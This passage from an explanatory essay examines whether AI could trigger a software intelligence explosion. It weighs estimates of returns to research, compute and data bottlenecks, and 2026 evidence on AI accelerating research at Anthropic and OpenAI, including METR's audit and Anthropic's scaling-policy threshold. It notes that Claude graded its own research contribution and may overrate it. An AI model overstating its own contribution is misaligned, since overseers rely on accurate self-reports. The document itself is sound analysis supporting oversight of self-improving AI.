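AI researchers have had rapidly growing amounts of compute for experiments, and estimates based on papers or staff count some of the progress due to the extra chips as the researchers' own. This makes *r* look higher than it would be in a loop with a fixed stock of chips.

Some improvements also make a big difference only at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold came from changes that help equally at any scale. That 2.6-fold gain is roughly 9% a year, which would mean an *r* of only about 0.1 when compared with the growth in company staff. This probably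 understates *r* for the loop in question, because a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips could still use improvements that need large scale.

Ho and Whitfill also tried counting compute as part of research effort. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of OpenAI's research budget. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96.

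Holding the chips fixed makes the larger difference. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, automation can increase only the remaining third, and the relevant *r* falls to a third of the original estimate, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. Ho and Whitfill conclude that this puts all their estimates below 1, including the three that Chan and colleagues use. The tenfold calculation omits this reduction only because it assumes that compute never limits research.

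The two-thirds figure is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill estimate compute's share of the budget at 59% to 75%, and that share only indirectly indicates how much progress would slow without more chips. Still, this correction alone is large enough to change the predicted outcome from an explosion to progress that slows down.

### Thin data and miscounted researchers

A lack of data makes the estimates less certain but doesn't bias them in a particular direction. For each subfield, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency growth, not a year-by-year record like the one for chess. They had to assume steady progress, although reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may have sped it up.

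Longer records don't always help. Erdil and colleagues re-examined Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014. Researcher numbers and productivity rose together so steadily that the 67 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on growth, although the chess data did show an effect of research effort. Their ratio was easier to estimate, at about 0.25, but only by assuming that research effort matters. The claim that ideas are getting harder to find relies on the same assumption, so this uncertainty weakens the sceptics' evidence too.

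Miscounting researchers can bias *r* either way. Researchers in one field often use ideas from another. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think their estimate of *r* is probably too low because they count only company staff and compute. Both have grown more slowly at universities, so including universities would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise *r*. But academic ideas may contribute little if they fail at the scale of a frontier model.

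The chip data show how much this choice can matter. If we count only Intel's research, effort grew by 13.6% a year and *r* is about 2.6. With the narrowest industry-wide count, effort grew by 4.8% a year and *r* is about 7.

### Narrow measures of progress

Most of the estimates measure how efficiently a company can train a model to a fixed score. They leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding, and they give no extra weight to a model that can do something no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. Chan and colleagues expect these omissions to make the estimates of *r* too low. If adding more researchers cannot make up for a lack of talent, a gain in capability adds more to research than the same gain in efficiency.

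Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether accounting for intelligence would raise or lower *r*. More intelligent researchers might be extremely valuable, which would raise it. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than training efficiency, so using it as the measure of progress would lower *r*. Without an agreed scale of intelligence, nobody can say which effect is larger.

Training efficiency also differs from inference efficiency, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both. Tadepalli tried to measure inference efficiency more directly, but the estimates of efficiency growth he combined differ by more than a factor of ten. This uncertainty matters a great deal because the central estimate, 1.07, is so close to 1.

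The true value of *r* could be up to four times as high as estimated if Eth and Davidson are right about the progress that the estimates miss, but it should be a third as high if Ho and Whitfill are right about compute. These corrections are larger than the distance between most of the central estimates and 1, so the historical data do not establish whether *r* is above or below 1. The data do make it hard to argue that diminishing returns alone rule out an explosion.

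### How long the returns would last

Even an accurate estimate of *r* describes only past progress. AI researchers have already made some easy improvements that they cannot repeat, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. If the remaining improvements are much harder to find, *r* will be lower in future. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. They also warn that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once would slow progress further.

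Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that human intelligence is near the limit, so they see no good reason to expect progress to stop just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all of AI research. Their argument about where the limit lies is reasonable, but *r* could drop below 1 long before software reached that limit.

The tenfold speed-up would require *r* to stay high while software became about 370 times better on the same chips. Gundlach and colleagues found a larger gain between 2012 and 2023, but the stock of chips was also growing during that time. If λ and β are half as large as Chan and colleagues assume, software would have to become about 130,000 times better to reach the same speed-up, so the easy gains would be more likely to run out first.

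## Could compute, data or tasks AI cannot do hold progress back?

A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would still need chips to run experiments, data to train the next model, and time for the training to finish. If one of these stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplied, it could hold progress back even if the returns to research effort had been high in the past. If AI cannot do some research tasks, those could also hold progress back, because people would still have to do them at their own pace.

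### Chips for experiments

Researchers seldom know in advance whether a change to a model will help, so they have to try it, and that takes compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptical argument before disputing it. On this argument, AI systems doing research could plan experiments better and waste less compute, but only up to a point, after which progress would depend on how many experiments the chips could run. Each advance would need more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow down if the number of chips stayed fixed.

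This argument depends on how well thinking can replace compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose wages double relative to the price of machines. If σ is 0, firms keep the same number of machines per worker, because each input is useless without the other, like taxis and drivers. If σ is 1, they use twice as many machines per worker, and if σ is 2, four times as many.

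When σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one input limits output, however much of the other a firm adds. When σ is exactly 1, output has no limit, but holding one input fixed weakens the effect of adding more of the other. Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute, which cut *r* to a third, corresponds to this middle case.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. If σ is above 1, progress on fixed chips accelerates when *r* is above 1, as in the usual test. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They consider that fairly implausible, because a human research team of constant size could then produce an explosion without AI.

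Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated average pay, the number of employees, the rental price of chips per calculation, and the compute used for research. They analysed these figures in two ways and got opposite results.

The first analysis treats compute as the input. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their compute per employee by far more than the change in price. The estimated σ is 2.58, so a doubling of wages relative to the price of compute went with a sixfold increase in compute per employee. If this estimate is right, extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

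The second analysis assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so it counts how many experiments near that size a company can afford. This gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for taxis and drivers.

The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If calculations halve in price but the largest training run needs ten times as many, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. In both analyses, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, this suggests they were choosing it in place of staff. But if the experiments they needed were getting more expensive, it suggests that staff could not replace those experiments.

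Neither estimate is very secure. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute differently. The second stayed near or below 0 in most of their checks.

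Which of the two analyses to accept depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from a series of small training runs, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such predictions. But some changes, like the transformer, help much more at large scale than a small test would suggest.

Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument, although the number of researchers and total compute both rose quickly over the same period, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer frontier-sized experiments.

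Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling may be high. The table shows how fast progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and today's chips, if labour and compute have equal weight in the equation.

| σ | Highest possible speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling |

Economists' estimates for labour and machinery in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. Forethought expects AI research to fall between 0.83 and 1, for several reasons. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making workers more able. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess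 was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the typical one. Over longer periods, firms also find ways of working that suit whatever they have in abundance, and AI researchers might do this in days.

Some of this is guesswork, especially Forethought's judgement that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible. Overall, it estimated a 10–40% chance that software progress on fixed hardware could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, which is a very demanding test. A ceiling of six times today's speed would still fit a year of progress at today's rate into two months. A compute bottleneck could therefore rule out the more extreme forecasts and still allow an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues use the term.

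### When half the work cannot be sped up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do half of the work. If AI does its half ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, which is 1.8 times as fast as before. If AI does its half instantly, the project still takes 50 days, which is only twice as fast as before.

A company could rearrange the work to get round some of this. Where people's judgement is scarce, it could run more checks, read more of the literature or prepare more alternatives, and so get by with less judgement per project. How far this works is again a question of substitution, this time between research tasks. In the model that Tadepalli published in October 2026, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and the ceiling on research output is

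(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people could produce alone. Here *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, taken from an economic model of AI automation by Epoch AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if tasks cannot replace each other (σ = 0) | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 35 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
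| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

A modest amount of substitution makes a very large difference to progress, and so does automating the last tenth of the work. The tasks left to people limit progress, but that limit rises as AI takes over more of them. Hard tasks therefore stop an acceleration only if AI takes them over too slowly.

These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour, and Tadepalli's model has a second limit for when AI labour is scarce. Research output cannot exceed the combined work of the people and the AI systems. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for AI systems that do the work of 1,000 more, its output can at most double, even if AI can do every task. To get past this limit without more chips, the systems have to do more or better work with the compute they have.

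### Are AI systems improving fast enough in both ways?

These two limits correspond to Tadepalli's two versions of *r*, which must both be above 1 for progress on fixed chips to keep accelerating. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, the efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles, and the capability return is how many times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles.

Efficiency is the easier one to estimate. Tadepalli combined four measures of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen, giving most weight to the cost of running models. By this estimate, efficiency grew by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale (about 2.5-fold), while the staff of AI companies grew by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first figure by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. On the central estimate, doubling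 research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability indirectly from METR's time horizons:

1. Assume that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
2. Use 96 METR tasks, which skilled people had completed against the clock, to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
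3. Take the rate at which time horizons have doubled since 2023, once every 131 days, and count only the 46% of that growth that comes from better software rather than more compute.
4. Compare the result with the growth in research staff, allowing for some substitution between tasks.

The capability return is estimated at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of research effort divides the share of the work that only people can do by about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

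Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six uncertain inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In 37%, only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

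The capability estimate is probably too optimistic. No clean line separates the tasks real AI systems can do from those they cannot. GPT-5, for example, always failed some of METR's tasks and always completed others of similar length. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and scores, unlike choosing a research direction. A company's models could complete week-long programming projects while people still had to do some short tasks that require judgement, and those tasks would limit the pace of progress. But the capability return could fall by two-thirds and still be above 1.

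A more serious omission is the compute that a company needs to train new models and run experiments. Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. The simulations therefore exclude the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. With an efficiency return of only 1.07, even a mild shortage of compute for experiments would stop the acceleration.

Another omission could make the model underestimate progress. If AI became better than any person at choosing which research to pursue, the model would count this only as greater efficiency at one task, even though better choices might speed up the whole field. The model also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it cannot describe what would happen after full automation.

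### Training data

Language models learned mostly from text that people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, new text will appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. People may also struggle to demonstrate good work to systems that already do it better.

AI companies already get around part of this shortage by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. This works well for much of AI research, because an agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether the resulting model improved. But each test uses chips, so the method partly replaces a shortage of data with a shortage of compute. It also works less well for judgement. The agents in the shadow evaluations needed to recognise that their experiments were too weak to answer the question, and no simple test can score that.

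In a separate article on data, Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of computer code to learn from but little that shows good research taste, and companies might have to record their researchers' screens or build practice exercises for most parts of the job. Forethought is more confident that once AI had caught up with human researchers, an explosion would not need ever more data of the same kind. Software progress includes getting the same performance from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each new experiment.

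But it would need better data. Companies now improve their training data largely by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. An AI system that had surpassed the best human experts would have to produce better examples itself. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but expects the process to be slower and to use up scarce compute.

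New research methods create a related problem, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models work well with the transformer because their training data includes millions of articles, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AI systems invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it. They might match human researchers on the old methods but fall behind them on the new ones, until they had written enough practice material or learned to manage with less.

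Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If poorer data made successive doublings of 12, 8.5 and 6 months 50% longer, they would take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so each would still be shorter than the one before.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a constant handicap. In this example, a handicap that grew by 41% with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. In a loop with an exponent *p* of 1.1, where each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, 7% growth would be enough. Nobody has measured whether the handicap would grow, but good examples might well become harder to produce as the systems moved further beyond what people could check.

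### Training runs that last for months

Large training runs already take three months or more, and Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that companies will reach this length around 2027. A very long run risks being overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods.

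More AI researchers cannot make a training run much shorter, because a model is trained through a long series of small adjustments, each starting from the result of the last. Trammell points out that extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but a single chain of calculations finishes sooner only with better technology, such as faster chips. A company also could not avoid the wait by testing every possible model at once. If each of a model's 10 trillion internal numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

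If every new model took three months to train, a company could build four successive models a year. For one year to bring ten years of progress at today's pace, each model would have to add two and a half years' worth. That is possible, but it is a much larger step than companies now make from one model to the next.

A company can shorten the wait by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, or by using more efficient training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, the company can train an equally good model in half the time on the same chips. But if it wants better models as well as shorter loops, it has to divide each efficiency gain between the two. Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear how far either approach can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes of this kind would limit progress.

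### Chips, energy and laboratories

A software-driven intelligence explosion would run on existing chips, so a shortage of new factories or power stations could not prevent it. These shortages matter if software progress on existing chips is too weak to cause an explosion without more hardware.

Hardware grows more slowly because companies have to build it. Epoch AI started one estimate with OpenAI's stock of compute, worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But larger projects take longer to plan and build, and Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the delay, which moves the date to around 2035. Data centres also need electricity, and new power stations and transmission lines take years to build. AI could speed up the planning, but concrete would still have to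 set and suppliers would still have to make transformers and turbines.

An AI system can test a new training method in hours, but laboratory and clinical research takes longer because cells need time to grow and a trial may have to follow patients for five years. Chan and colleagues expect feedback in fields such as biology to be slower, noisier and more expensive than in AI research. AI could therefore improve very quickly at designing AI while medicine and manufacturing advance much more slowly. Better simulations and better choices of experiment would help, but AI systems would still need enough real measurements to determine when the simulations are reliable.

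Over several years, though, growth in hardware could remove the main obstacle to the software loop, because experiments are a bottleneck only while the stock of chips is fixed. If AI also helps design better chips and automate the factories, the company gets more researchers and more compute for their experiments.

Davidson and colleagues simulated such combined loops, and their simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth as long as AI takes over the other tasks fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's model. But the calculation shows only what would happen at a given speed of automation. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much they would slow the rest.

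## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research and engineering, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much. The figures describe three quantities that people often confuse:

- The share of work that AI does, such as the percentage of a company's code that a model writes.
- Labour uplift, which is how much more work staff get done with AI than without it.
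- Acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did at an earlier, stated rate.

The share of code AI writes, the amount staff get done and the speed at which models improve don't necessarily rise together. If checking a model's code takes almost as long as writing it, AI can write 90% of the code while staff get little more done. If experiments have to wait for chips, staff can get three times as much done while the models improve only slightly faster.

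### How much of the work AI does

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure to count. By mid-2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Staff thought Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The Decoder reports that Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's leadership puts the current share above 90%, counting scripts and experimental code.

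Code is only part of AI development, so Anthropic introduced a broader measure in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research and development as a whole. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
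2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude grader rated the work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By August, AI "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

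The rise is very fast, but Claude did both the investigating and the grading, and it may overrate its own contribution. The 26% is a share of the work, not a speedup. If AI did that share instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would take 74% as long, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

OpenAI's figures mostly show how heavily its researchers use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

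By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research teams were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean research is three times as fast. The figure counts the hours that agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total.

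Spending has the same limitation. Patel notes that the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 worth of agent use a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Emberson valued the researchers' usage at the prices outside customers pay in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These figures show that researchers find the agents useful enough to keep using them more, but they don't measure how much research results from that use.

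An AI "intern" can finish some jobs lasting several days, but it still fails many shorter ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

### How much more staff get done

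Labour uplift is harder to measure, because you need to know how long the work would have taken without AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

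That result is now history as a measure of how useful AI is, because the tools have improved so much. When METR ran a later version of the trial, the raw results pointed to an 18% speed-up among developers who returned and 4% among new recruits. METR (2026) considers even these numbers very weak evidence, and thinks the first problem below made them too low:

- Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI.
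- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up.
- Some developers ran several agents at once, so METR could not measure reliably how long each task took.

The first trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed, and many of the companies' uplift figures are such estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about its Mythos Preview model. Their median estimate was that it let them produce four times as much, though The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that informal estimates from Anthropic's staff had reached about 12 times by November.

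METR has objected to Anthropic's use of such surveys before. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR still runs its own surveys, which METR (2026) calls a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. In its survey, METR asks separately about speed and about the value of what people produce. The two can differ a good deal because AI also makes it easy to do work that was barely worth doing.

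### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic also measures how much code its staff contribute, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, they each contributed eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how large the true gain could be.

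Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model, research output is then the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of other work, such as thinking and discussing results. If the other work stays the same, eight times as much code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much output.

In Kwa's model, this answer hardly depends on σ, which here is how well extra code can replace other work. The table shows three cases that all produce eight times as much code.

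| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift most of their time to the other work, so coding must have become enormously faster for them to produce so much code. A much smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, because they then spend most of the day coding. These differences in coding time and coding speed nearly cancel out.

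The calculation is much more sensitive to the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, though the estimate is rough. Dividing the increase in code by 1.8 reduces it to 4.4 times and gives an uplift of 2.1.

AI also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague who disagreed with Kwa's conclusion, suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for an uplift of only about 1.6.

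Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and Kwa does not think the newer models are much wordier. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5.

Research speeds up by less than the uplift because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. So even if every line of code is as useful as before, eight times as much code corresponds to less than twice the pace of research.

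### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November and described in detail in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

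METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

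The result depends on the method. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimated speedup also depends on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. Anthropic's figures from April 2026 show progress 1.9 times as fast if the change came with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it came with Opus 4.6, one model later. METR adds that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. As with chess ratings, a point near the top of the index may not represent the same gain in ability as a point lower down.

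METR is less certain about the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and other causes for 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to it in late 2025.

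The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

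Bot Mutiny describes other limits on the assessment's independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its judgement is still stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, but weaker than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

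Anthropic's own estimate had been slightly lower. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

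People outside the companies could see much less of this. Ramez Naam, who had challenged METR's time horizons, wrote a September 2026 essay titled "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", and the public evidence partly justified the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump with the Mythos model, with no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the data from Anthropic's public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, ruled out that explanation.

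The unreleased models are evidence against part of the sceptical case, but it's still unclear what benchmark scores mean. Naam's comparison of published success rates suggested that AI does much worse on employees' real work than on METR's tasks. If so, test scores could rise twice as fast while usefulness in ordinary work rose more slowly. METR itself considers the link between its benchmark results and broader capability uncertain.

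### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
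2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, and did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to the same view. It says that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed their early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

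The second condition requires only a plausible link to AI, and METR's guess of 80% easily satisfies it. It is less clear whether the first is met, because the central estimate of 1.9 is just below two and comes from well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared the past year with the average rate over an earlier period, which may be lower than the fastest sustained rate. However, the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so if the company expected a further increase, it could meet the condition before its scores showed one. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public figures do not establish it.

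Cotra also works out how much labour uplift it would take to double the pace of progress:

1. AI capability depends on both training compute and software. If both used to contribute equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and there is no extra compute for experiments, labour uplift has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or about four to nine times.
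3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary uplift would have risen to perhaps ten times.

A tenfold uplift in this sense helps more than giving every researcher nine extra colleagues. It is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

The uplift of about nine times is far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, but Kwa counted only help with coding and used data that ended in June. It is close to the 12 times that Anthropic employees report, although their reports are informal. The calculation also magnifies any error in its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's analysis of all developers, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the uplift in the second step would be about three times instead of nine.

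### Why a speed-up is not yet a self-sustaining loop

AI could double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require a self-sustaining loop, in which each improvement in AI adds enough research to make up for the next one being harder to find, even with no more staff or chips. The growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models doesn't test this, because the company's training compute was growing too.

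Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped getting better at research. Software would improve much faster at first, but the easier ideas would run out sooner, and progress would gradually slow towards the rate that hiring and new chips could support. For software to keep improving twice as fast as before, research effort would have to keep growing twice as fast as before.

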